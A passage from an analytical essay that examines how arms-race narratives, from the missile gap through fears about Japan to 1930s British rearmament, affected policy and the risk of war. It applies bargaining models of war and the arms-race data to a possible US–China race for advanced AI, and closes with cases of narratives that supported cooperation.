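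But ignorance should produce some guesses that are too low, and every agency guessed too high. The agencies also had reasons to doubt their estimates. By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out 25 ICBM tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 an expert panel had expected. Analysts could not identify a single operational launch site outside the test ranges. They calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to half a million construction workers, but they could find no sign of such a workforce.

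The agencies filled the gap with beliefs about what the Soviet Union wanted. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, reported in 1960 that the agencies disagreed about missile numbers mainly because they disagreed about Soviet aims. Some thought Moscow wanted military superiority, others a strong deterrent, and others a modest force while it concentrated on space. The Air Force's intelligence chief was sure it wanted decisive superiority, so he expected the most missiles. In this case, a story about the rival's intentions helped determine the estimate of its power.

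The agencies' own interests affected their estimates too. The Air Force, which would get most of any new American missiles, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. The CIA had no missiles to buy and chose a figure in between, which was still far too high. Budgets can explain why the agencies' estimates differed better than why all of them were too high.

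Better information corrected the forecasts. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate, which lowered the figure to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still insisted on about 50. The new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91.

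### A build-up that outlived its reason

After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen nuclear weapons programmes at once. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, yet the administration asked Congress that spring for more missile submarines and a larger capacity to build Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen, though General Thomas Power, who commanded its nuclear bombers and missiles, had pressed for 10,000.

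David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) recounts a White House meeting at which Kennedy's advisers argued that a few hundred missiles would do as much good as the 950 McNamara was requesting. McNamara agreed. When Kennedy asked why he wanted 950, he said it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". If the anecdote is accurate, the story still affected policy after the people in charge had stopped believing it.

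A realist can reply that the United States had other reasons to want many missiles. It had promised to defend Western Europe against a larger Soviet army, and according to the September estimate, the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them able to hit Europe. Nobody could be sure how many ICBMs Moscow would have by 1970. McNamara said in 1967 that uncertainty about Soviet plans had led the country to buy more than it turned out to need. These reasons justify a large force but do not explain why officials would choose a number they considered excessive. The missile gap probably made the build-up faster and larger, though the United States would have built hundreds of missiles without it.

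A crisis followed, but not a war. In October 1961 the administration publicly announced that the United States was far ahead, a lead that Khrushchev's boasts had helped to create. The announcement ended his bluff. The next year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs and partly to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

### Racing against a rival that is not racing

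Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl cite the missile gap as a warning in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. They argue that American leaders and experts have more than once "sprinted" for a weapon because they wrongly believed an enemy was ahead or close behind.

Belfield and Ruhl's second example is the atomic bomb. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his armaments minister and physicists told him that a bomb would take three to four years. The Manhattan Project therefore led to nuclear weapons sooner without stopping a German bomb. Belfield and Ruhl report that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard came to see urging the US government to act as the greatest mistake of their lives, and that Daniel Ellsberg came to see his work on nuclear strategy during the missile gap the same way.

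Belfield and Ruhl accept that some sprints are justified, and that scientists who knew little about the German programme were right to push for a bomb in 1942. A government can make a reasonable decision based on a false belief. Belfield and Ruhl want governments to gather better intelligence and be more willing to hear dissent, such as the Army and Navy's doubts about the missile gap.

They make one small error in repeating Ellsberg's statement that the 1961 intelligence estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The estimate gave a range of 10 to 25, and analysts worked out the figure of four later. This matters a little because officials in September 1961 were less certain than the story implies.

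Better intelligence also only partly solves the problem. It corrected the estimate of Soviet missiles within months but did not stop the build-up. Officials who have just exaggerated a threat may also underestimate the next one. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in the 1970s that most American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers after 1961 were too low. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites his work to argue against the idea that the United States was the main cause of the nuclear arms race.

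Belfield and Ruhl worry about AI because outsiders cannot easily check what software can do. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on copying it, much as Khrushchev did with missiles. Belfield and Ruhl also wrote that warnings of an "AI gap" were overheated because the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. But David Sacks estimated in 2026 that the American lead was only a matter of months, so warnings that were exaggerated at the time may have become more accurate since.

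### American alarm over Japan

In the 1980s Americans worried that Japan, an ally, would overtake them. Japanese companies passed American ones in worldwide chip sales in 1986 and dominated the market for memory chips, which American weapons used. The politician Shintaro Ishihara wrote in *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989) that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

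Dozens of American books described Japan as a danger. Unpopular Front's *The Almost Rising Sun* quotes a 1991 book by William Dietrich warning that Japan threatened American freedoms as much as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had. The same year, George Friedman and Meredith LeBard published *The Coming War with Japan*. In a 1991 C-SPAN interview of the same title, Friedman said that conflict with Japan would dominate at least the next generation, as conflict with the Soviet Union had dominated the last two. Kirkus Reviews noted that Friedman and LeBard meant a shooting war, not a struggle over trade.

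Friedman and LeBard based this prediction on power, geography and interests rather than fear of Japanese engineering. According to the New York Review of Books, they argued that America had tolerated Japanese competition because it needed Japan against the Soviet Union, and that this reason was disappearing. Chronicles adds that they saw the danger in Japan's weakness, since its economy depended on distant supplies and markets. They expected America to shut out Japanese goods and Japan to look for security elsewhere. This realist forecast was wrong. That does not refute realism, because other realists could point to Japan's dependence on American protection, but the forecast shows that people can also use the balance of power to tell a frightening story.

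The alarm did change economic policy. In 1986 the US government pressed Japan into an agreement on chip prices and access to the Japanese market. The next year it put 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, saying that Japan had broken the agreement. It also began paying about $100 million a year towards Sematech, a research partnership of American chipmakers. Much of this would have happened without talk of national decline, because the chip companies were losing money and had good lobbyists.

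Fujitsu's failed bid for Fairchild is harder to explain by interests alone. In 1987 the Japanese company dropped its bid for the American chipmaker after members of Reagan's cabinet objected on national security grounds. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a foreign-controlled company with French roots, so the objection was evidently to Japanese ownership rather than foreign ownership in general. But there was also a practical reason to treat the two companies differently, because Fujitsu competed with American firms in chips and supercomputers, while Schlumberger mainly served the oil industry. The Japan story probably made it easier to win support for the objection.

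By the mid-1990s the alarm had faded. The National Interest's *Making Sense of Japan* describes a Japanese economy in its fourth year of almost no growth, with a fragile stock market and banks full of bad debts. American companies had regained the lead in chips in 1993. Realists expect alarm to rise and fall with a rival's strength.

Despite years of loud talk about a technological contest, Japan and the United States never came near a war. They had no territorial dispute, Japan spent only about 1 per cent of its national income on defence, and tens of thousands of American troops were stationed there. The two countries also saw each other as allies, and nobody can tell how much of the peace was due to that and how much to Japan's dependence on American protection. The comparison with China has limits, since China has nuclear weapons, a large army and a claim to Taiwan, and does not rely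 on America for its defence.

### British air rearmament in the 1930s

In November 1934 Churchill, then out of office, warned the House of Commons that the German air force would match Britain's within a year and be nearly twice its size by 1937. Stanley Baldwin, soon to be prime minister again, replied that Germany had less than half Britain's air strength in Europe. The following March Hitler told two British ministers that he had already reached parity. He was exaggerating, as Khrushchev later would, but this time the rival was in fact arming quickly. In May Baldwin admitted that he had been completely wrong about how fast Germany would build aircraft.

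Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) puts aircraft production in 1936 at about 5,100 in Germany and 1,900 in Britain. Many of the German aircraft were trainers, and Churchill's numbers were often too high, but he was right that the balance was shifting toward Germany and right about Hitler's intentions.

Another story, that arms races lead to war, probably made British governments slower to rearm than the balance of power justified. Edward Grey, foreign secretary in 1914, wrote in his 1925 memoirs that the growth of armaments, and the fear it caused, had made the First World War inevitable. Many voters agreed and saw new weapons as a step towards another war. Baldwin told the Commons in 1936 that his party would certainly have lost an election if it had campaigned for rearmament in 1933. He had an interest in blaming the voters, though, and the Treasury also resisted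 spending during the Depression.

The alarm proved useful when Britain rearmed. The government ordered Hurricane and Spitfire fighters in 1936, built a chain of radar stations, and gave fighters priority over bombers at the end of 1937, partly because fighters were cheaper. Those decisions helped Britain survive the German air attacks of 1940. Britain's rearmament can hardly have provoked the war, because Hitler wanted to expand whatever Britain did. This case fits the deterrence model, in which restraint encourages the rival.

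Alarm also did harm. In 1937 British planners expected a German bombing campaign to kill 600,000 people in sixty days, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Wesley Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), a history of British intelligence on Nazi Germany, finds that officials first underestimated the German air force and then, from about 1936, overestimated it. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his cabinet that he had flown over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. That month, a German air force study concluded that the force could not defeat Britain from its existing bases.

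Fear of bombing was one reason Chamberlain let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. He also doubted that the public or the Commonwealth would fight for it, and he believed he could satisfy Hitler. The exaggerated threat of bombing therefore made war less likely in the autumn of 1938, but the concession strengthened Germany for the war that began a year later.

### How much the stories explain

The missile gap is the best evidence that a race narrative can affect policy beyond what the balance of power explains. The belief that Moscow wanted superiority inflated estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and political pressure to build continued after satellites had shown that the Soviets were behind. The German plan to seize Danish territory is the most alarming example because it was a plan for war, but the Kaiser never carried it out. In the British scare of 1909, the story of German deceit probably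 added no more than four British ships to a naval race that Germany had started.

In Britain in the early 1930s, a narrative against arms races had the opposite effect, leaving the country weaker than it needed to be. Japan gives the least support to the idea that narratives of technological competition lead to war. No story in these cases created a great-power rivalry where there was no clash of interests or shift in power. Where stories mattered, they mostly changed how quickly governments acted, how much they bought and how they interpreted uncertain evidence.

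These effects could still be dangerous in a crisis, but we can't tell from four chosen cases how often they occur. Historians remember the naval race because a world war followed it and the missile gap because the error was so large. Scares that passed without major consequences are easier to forget. Richard Cobden's *The Three Panics* (1862) described three waves of British alarm about a French invasion between 1847 and 1861, the last of them partly over France's new armoured warships. None was followed by war between the two countries.

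The cases also influenced one another. British voters in the 1930s were trying to avoid another 1914, and Americans in the 1950s were trying to avoid another Munich or Pearl Harbor. A researcher estimating how often technology scares lead to conflict would need a list of scares compiled without regard to how they ended, along with rivalries in which power shifted and nobody raised an alarm.

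## How technological racing could lead to war

Nobody has compiled a full list of technology scares, but political scientists have counted arms races. Since the 1970s they have tested whether disputes that followed a military build-up became wars more often than other disputes.

### Counting arms races and wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between great powers. He fitted a curve to each country's military spending to estimate how fast it was growing just before the dispute. He then multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so that the result would be high only if both were arming quickly. By this measure, 28 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of them became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

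Critics doubted that the gap could be so large. Wallace had not published his scores, and other researchers could not reproduce them. One country's very rapid build-up could also produce a high score even if its rival was hardly arming. The biggest problem was that Wallace counted each pair of opponents as a separate case, so either world war could supply many of his 23 cases.

In a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He counted a mutual build-up only if both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over three years. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a build-up became wars, compared with 10 of the other 74. If build-ups made no difference, one would expect about two wars among the 12, so three is little evidence of a link, though 12 cases are too few to rule one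 out.

Diehl added that almost 77 per cent of the wars had no mutual build-up before them. But 86 per cent of all the disputes had none either, so the first figure is not strong evidence that arms races are irrelevant.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Susan Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument by testing different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant whichever measure and list she used, and leaving out the contested cases from the world wars changed little. The table includes her test of Diehl's measure on all militarised disputes between major powers.

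| | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

All three studies started from disputes, so they could not show whether arms races prevent disputes. If a build-up frightens two countries into avoiding disputes, it never enters the data. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) therefore identified arms races first, whether or not a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, meaning countries that see each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. The software package peacesciencer reproduces their list of 71 arms races. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes than other rivals and were more likely to go to war.

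Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals give rates close to Sample's. War followed 21 per cent of the 95 confrontations that came after a mutual build-up, and 8 per cent of the rest. The measure of build-ups is still provisional, but a ratio of roughly three to one looks much more believable than Wallace's twenty to one.

### Rivalry as a common cause

If governments arm because they expect a war, arms races will tend to come before wars even if they don't cause them. Eritrea and Ethiopia, for example, began building up their forces around 1996 and went to war in 1998, but they also disagreed about where their border ran, which gave both countries a reason to arm and something to fight over. Similarly, the First World War came after the Anglo-German naval race, but that doesn't show that the race helped cause it.

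In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by asking for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues partly did this by comparing rivals with other rivals, and by using a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes. But the most hostile rivals are likely both to arm and to fight, so the link could still be spurious. The safest conclusion is still Wallace's, that arms races are at the very least an early warning of war.

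Data on 161 countries over 75 years even give some support to the opposite view, that military spending prevents conflict in the long run, though one country's spending is not the same as a race between two countries.

The researchers measured what governments spent on their armed forces, not the stories leaders told about their rivals. Their measure would also miss most of the competition in AI, where companies do most of the spending. So the three-to-one difference cannot simply be applied to AI. Judging whether an AI race is dangerous requires asking why any race would lead to war.

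### Why governments fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose two countries quarrel over something worth 100. Country A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If they fight, A can expect 50 (60 minus 10) and B 30 (40 minus 10). Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

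Disagreement about who is stronger can make a settlement impossible. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and B thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, A expects 70 from a war and B expects 50, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. Each may also want to hide a capability that would stop working once the other side knew about it.

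A coming shift in power can cause a war even if the two sides agree about their current strength. Suppose a new weapon will raise B's chance of winning to 90 per cent next year. B will then be able to limit A to 20, whereas A can expect 50 by fighting now. B could promise to be generous later, but nothing would force it to keep its promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A preventive war is one that a government starts to avoid facing a stronger rival later.

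A government that believes the race narrative expects this kind of shift, because in that narrative the winner's power lasts. There is some evidence that this belief affects what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This evidence is only suggestive, because the aggressive response was not necessarily military and the participants brought their own beliefs to the exercises.

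### A kind of power that is hard to measure

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI could make both of Fearon's problems worse. Both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win, because analysts cannot count AI capability as they count planes and missiles, and their tests of it are imprecise. A government might also not know that hackers had already broken into its military systems.

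Fearon draws a more hopeful conclusion about hacking in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay for a 2025 volume from RAND and Perry World House. Commanders who suspect that the enemy has hacked their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. If commanders on both sides have these doubts, attacking looks riskier, and hacking becomes what Fearon calls "a mild force for peace". But this works only if commanders suspect a problem, and Rendall and colleagues are worried about commanders who do not.

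Two other contributors to the volume disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors skip work on safety and security to save time. Countries in a race have good reasons to keep their progress secret, which is another problem for Kreps's argument.

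AI could also ease the problems Fearon identified. Rendall and colleagues accept that it might help inspectors monitor agreements, and might even let governments make promises they could not break. Such promises would remove the commitment problem, though nobody has yet shown how to make them possible.

### Preventive war between nuclear powers

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the project, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. A government also seems unlikely to take that risk over activity that looks harmless.

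Still, they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a government might take a similar risk rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it had clear evidence that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Their point about science fiction has also become less reassuring now that senior American officials are discussing guardrails for powerful AI.

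*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, although most warnings concern a desperate country that is falling behind. A country that has AGI may expect to win with few losses, while a country that is behind would have to attack a rival that may already be stronger.

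The record since 1945 supports the low estimate. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No government has yet started a preventive war against a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from developing a new technology, but none has yet believed that a new technology was about to make its own nuclear weapons useless.

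The newsletter Import AI quotes a later version of the RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which finds that an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring a decisive and lasting advantage. According to Import AI, this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling officials how powerful AI could become may help them prepare but may also give them a reason to attack.

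Fearon argues that the belief is wrong. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, yet neither country could safely invade it. To change this, AGI would have to let its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block almost all of those the enemy used.

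Fearon thinks a disarming attack is unlikely to succeed, because it would involve thousands of steps that all had to work the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. He doubts that missile defences would fully protect a country either, because even if they became nearly perfect, an enemy could smuggle a bomb in or send one by sea. New weapons also take time to build, and the other side can use that time to respond. Fearon concludes that the prospect of China getting AGI first does not justify extreme measures. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons.

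Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people speculating about how a superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection. He argues that if we can assume AI will do anything the laws of physics allow, we have no sensible way to choose between policies. His argument is the stronger one for the systems governments are likely to face soon, because he names particular obstacles an attacker would have to overcome. It is weaker for a superintelligence that nobody can yet describe.

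Even if Fearon is right, leaders might think otherwise. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead a country to attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. The race narrative could therefore make war more likely by spreading a false idea of what the winner could do.

Some strategists want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries could deter each other from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Wang had earlier told Trump to win the "AI war" in a newspaper advertisement. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

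Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also see the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a serious danger. They suggest making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain less from one. A country can do this without trusting anyone, but a rival might take heavily protected data centres as a sign that the country was preparing to race.

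### Pressure to strike first in a crisis

Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely. He sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. A government that strikes out of this fear starts a pre-emptive war, since it expects an attack within hours or days, whereas a preventive war is meant to avert a danger that may be years away.

Suppose American and Chinese commanders both suspect that AI can now find submarines and mobile missile launchers. In peacetime they can respond by adding decoys or changing where they keep their weapons. In a crisis they may not have time, and even if the suspicion is wrong, each side may fear that it will lose its weapons unless it uses them.

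An AI race could add to this pressure by speeding up the automation of warfare, which leaves people less time to decide. Rendall and colleagues fear that some governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have promised not to, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and a weak country that was losing ground might be tempted to build something similar. Adversaries can also trick AI systems, and the systems can miss things that people would notice. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that a machine programmed to assume that everyone acts rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

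This danger could arise much sooner than a preventive war over AGI, because it does not depend on superintelligence or on anyone's belief in it. But it requires a crisis that began for some other reason.

### Taiwan and its chip factories

Taiwan is the most obvious place for a crisis between the United States and China. China claims the island, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

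Taiwan's chip factories could also discourage a war, because fighting would probably destroy them or shut them down, which would hurt both China and America. However, American export controls have reduced what China would lose by limiting its access to the best chips made there. If Chinese leaders decided that AI would determine the balance of power, they might even see the loss of America's chip supply as an advantage of going to war. American leaders who believed the same thing would have a stronger reason to defend Taiwan.

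Fearon's model shows why higher stakes are dangerous. In the example above, the two countries could not reach a settlement if their estimates of A's chance of winning differed by more than 20 percentage points. If the prize were worth 200 instead of 100 and the costs of war stayed the same, a difference of more than 10 points would prevent a settlement. A story that makes Taiwan seem more valuable therefore makes smaller misjudgements dangerous. But Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, so AI would at most worsen an existing quarrel.

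Fearon's reassurance about nuclear weapons is least convincing for Taiwan, which has none. He accepts that being first to use AGI to improve its targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack. But on balance he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they advance, and an invasion fleet would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of sea.

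Fearon also compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker. If the race narrative convinced both governments that they must not lose Taiwan's chips, both would be willing to accept a higher risk of nuclear war.

### How much a story could add to the risk of war

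A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the effect of a narrative on racing combines with the effect of racing on war. Suppose the race narrative raises the chance that two rivals will race from 50 to 70 per cent, and that the chance of war between them is 3 per cent if they race and 1 per cent if they do not.

- **Without the narrative:** 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.0%
- **With the narrative:** 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 1% = 2.4%

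The narrative raises the chance of war by 0.4 percentage points, or one extra war for every 250 such rivalries. This is the increase in the chance of racing (20 percentage points) multiplied by how much racing raises the chance of war (2 percentage points). The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk without the narrative | Risk with it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
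| Original numbers | 2.0% | 2.4% | +0.4 |
| The narrative raises the chance of racing to 90% | 2.0% | 2.8% | +0.8 |
| War is 5% likely with racing | 3.0% | 3.8% | +0.8 |
| War is 10% likely with racing | 5.5% | 7.3% | +1.8 |
| War is 5% likely with racing and 3% without | 4.0% | 4.4% | +0.4 |
| Racing deters war: 1% with racing, 3% without | 2.0% | 1.6% | −0.4 |

The result depends most on how much racing raises the chance of war. With the original war risks, the narrative would add only 1 percentage point to that chance even if it made a race certain. By contrast, nobody knows how much racing adds, or whether it adds anything. The original numbers assume that war is three times as likely with a race, which is about the ratio in Sample's data. If half of the extra risk came from the underlying rivalry, racing would add 1 percentage point instead of 2, and the narrative would add only 0.2.

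The calculation also assumes that the narrative affects the risk of war only by causing a race. But leaders who believe that the winner will dominate the world permanently may be more willing to fight once a race is under way. If the narrative also raises the chance of war during a race from 3 to 5 per cent, the total risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8%, and the narrative adds 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.4. In this example, most of the added risk comes from leaders' greater willingness to fight during a race, rather than from the race becoming more likely.

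## How narratives can support cooperation between rivals

A leader who holds back from a race has to defend that choice in public, just as one who speeds up does. Opponents will call it weakness, and they may be right if the rival takes advantage. A narrative can help by giving voters, generals and allies a reason to accept restraint.

Leaders can name a danger that threatens both sides. In the June 1963 speech that departed from the Cold War narrative, Kennedy reminded Americans that they and the Russians "all breathe the same air". Within two months the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

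Narratives can also present security as something rivals can only achieve together. In 1982 an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme called this "common security". If frightening a rival makes it arm, a country can become safer by making the rival less afraid.

Rivals can also describe a problem as ordinary business rather than a security threat, which Wæver called desecuritisation. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox, and Soviet and American health officials worked on eradication throughout the space race. Neither country had to give up weapons or trust the other's military to take part. Smallpox was gone by the end of the 1970s, although the Soviet military was secretly developing the virus as a weapon in the same years.

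### Threats to all humanity

Macrosecuritisation means presenting something as an existential threat to a group larger than one state, sometimes all of humanity. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Macrosecuritisation can end a rivalry, but it can also organise one, as in their leading example, the Cold War, when each superpower persuaded many other countries that its opponent threatened their whole way of life.

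Buzan and Wæver describe the Copenhagen School's theory as holding that states easily come to see each other as threats, while people who warn of a threat to all humanity struggle to find an audience. No world parliament can vote for emergency measures, so a president who believes that a weapon endangers the whole species still needs the consent of people who represent one country, and they will ask who gets ahead if that country stops developing it.

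Lewis Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that great-power rivalry has shaped how people talk about national security in ways that obscure the security of humanity as a whole. Jones concludes that governments will protect humanity only if they come to see doing so as part of their national interest.

### The plan to control atomic energy in 1946

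In January 1946 the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly created a commission to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. That March a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed doing this by having an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous factories. They thought inspections alone would fail, because a country making fuel for power stations has already done much of the work of making a bomb. Under their plan, if a government seized the mines or factories, other governments would have time to respond.

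Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented a revised plan in June. He told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Under his revisions, violators would face punishments that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban the bomb first and destroy all existing bombs within three months.

The two governments agreed about the danger but not about who would take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it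 was never adopted.

Neither Truman nor Stalin had fully accepted the story that Baruch told. Truman warned Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The plan's failure is therefore poor evidence that it was promising and failed because of a race narrative. The Soviet dictatorship feared foreign inspectors and the United States did not want to lose its nuclear monopoly, so they would have found it hard to agree under any narrative.

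### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall builds on work by Nathan Sears and uses the example of the nuclear bomb to explain why such plans fail. Rendall gives two reasons in a forum post about the article, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*.

One obstacle to international control of atomic energy was that people disagreed about the threat when it would have been easiest to act. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted such control, and some wanted a world government. But Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their armed forces and alliances around the bomb. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when its effects are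 least certain.

The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to prevent major wars, but if deterrence fails, the resulting war would be far worse. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year (an invented figure), a president who served eight years would face a risk of about 8 per cent, but the risk over a century would be 63 per cent. Each generation of leaders can therefore benefit from deterrence and leave most of the risk to later ones.

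Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians already thought a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. According to research that Rendall quotes, people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and unemployment or inflation as a problem for today. They also felt that they could do nothing about nuclear war. A story of shared danger may therefore need to include a practical remedy to change policy.

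Rendall thinks the same could happen with AI, where each step might look safe enough even if the accumulated risk is high. But he accepts that deterrence may be a good gamble for people alive now. If so, states may have kept nuclear weapons because doing so served those people's interests, rather than because nobody told the story of shared danger well enough.

### Gorbachev's new thinking

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, told the Communist Party's congress in February 1986 that security could only be mutual. Soviet leaders before him had long held that peace depended on matching the military strength of a hostile capitalist world. In Gorbachev's "new thinking", the survival of humanity came before class struggle, and the Soviet Union needed only enough weapons to defend itself.

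Some of these ideas came from abroad. Georgy Arbatov, who advised several Soviet leaders on America, had sat on the Palme commission. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes how American and Soviet scientists and doctors met for decades and how Gorbachev took up their proposals. In 1986, for example, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site to show that outsiders could check whether a country had stopped testing.

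The main result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty also let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases, which earlier Soviet leaders had refused to allow because they saw inspections as a cover for spying.

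Giving up twice as many missiles as the enemy was a defeat under the old narrative but a good bargain under the new one. The Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe had led NATO to deploy American missiles that could hit Soviet targets in roughly ten minutes, so removing both sets made the Soviet Union safer.

Reagan's narrative about the Soviet Union also changed. In 1983 he called it an "evil empire". He later wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn that Soviet leaders truly feared an American attack. In 1985 he and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". When a reporter in Moscow asked him about the "evil empire" phrase in 1988, he said he had been talking about another era.

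### Ideas or economic decline

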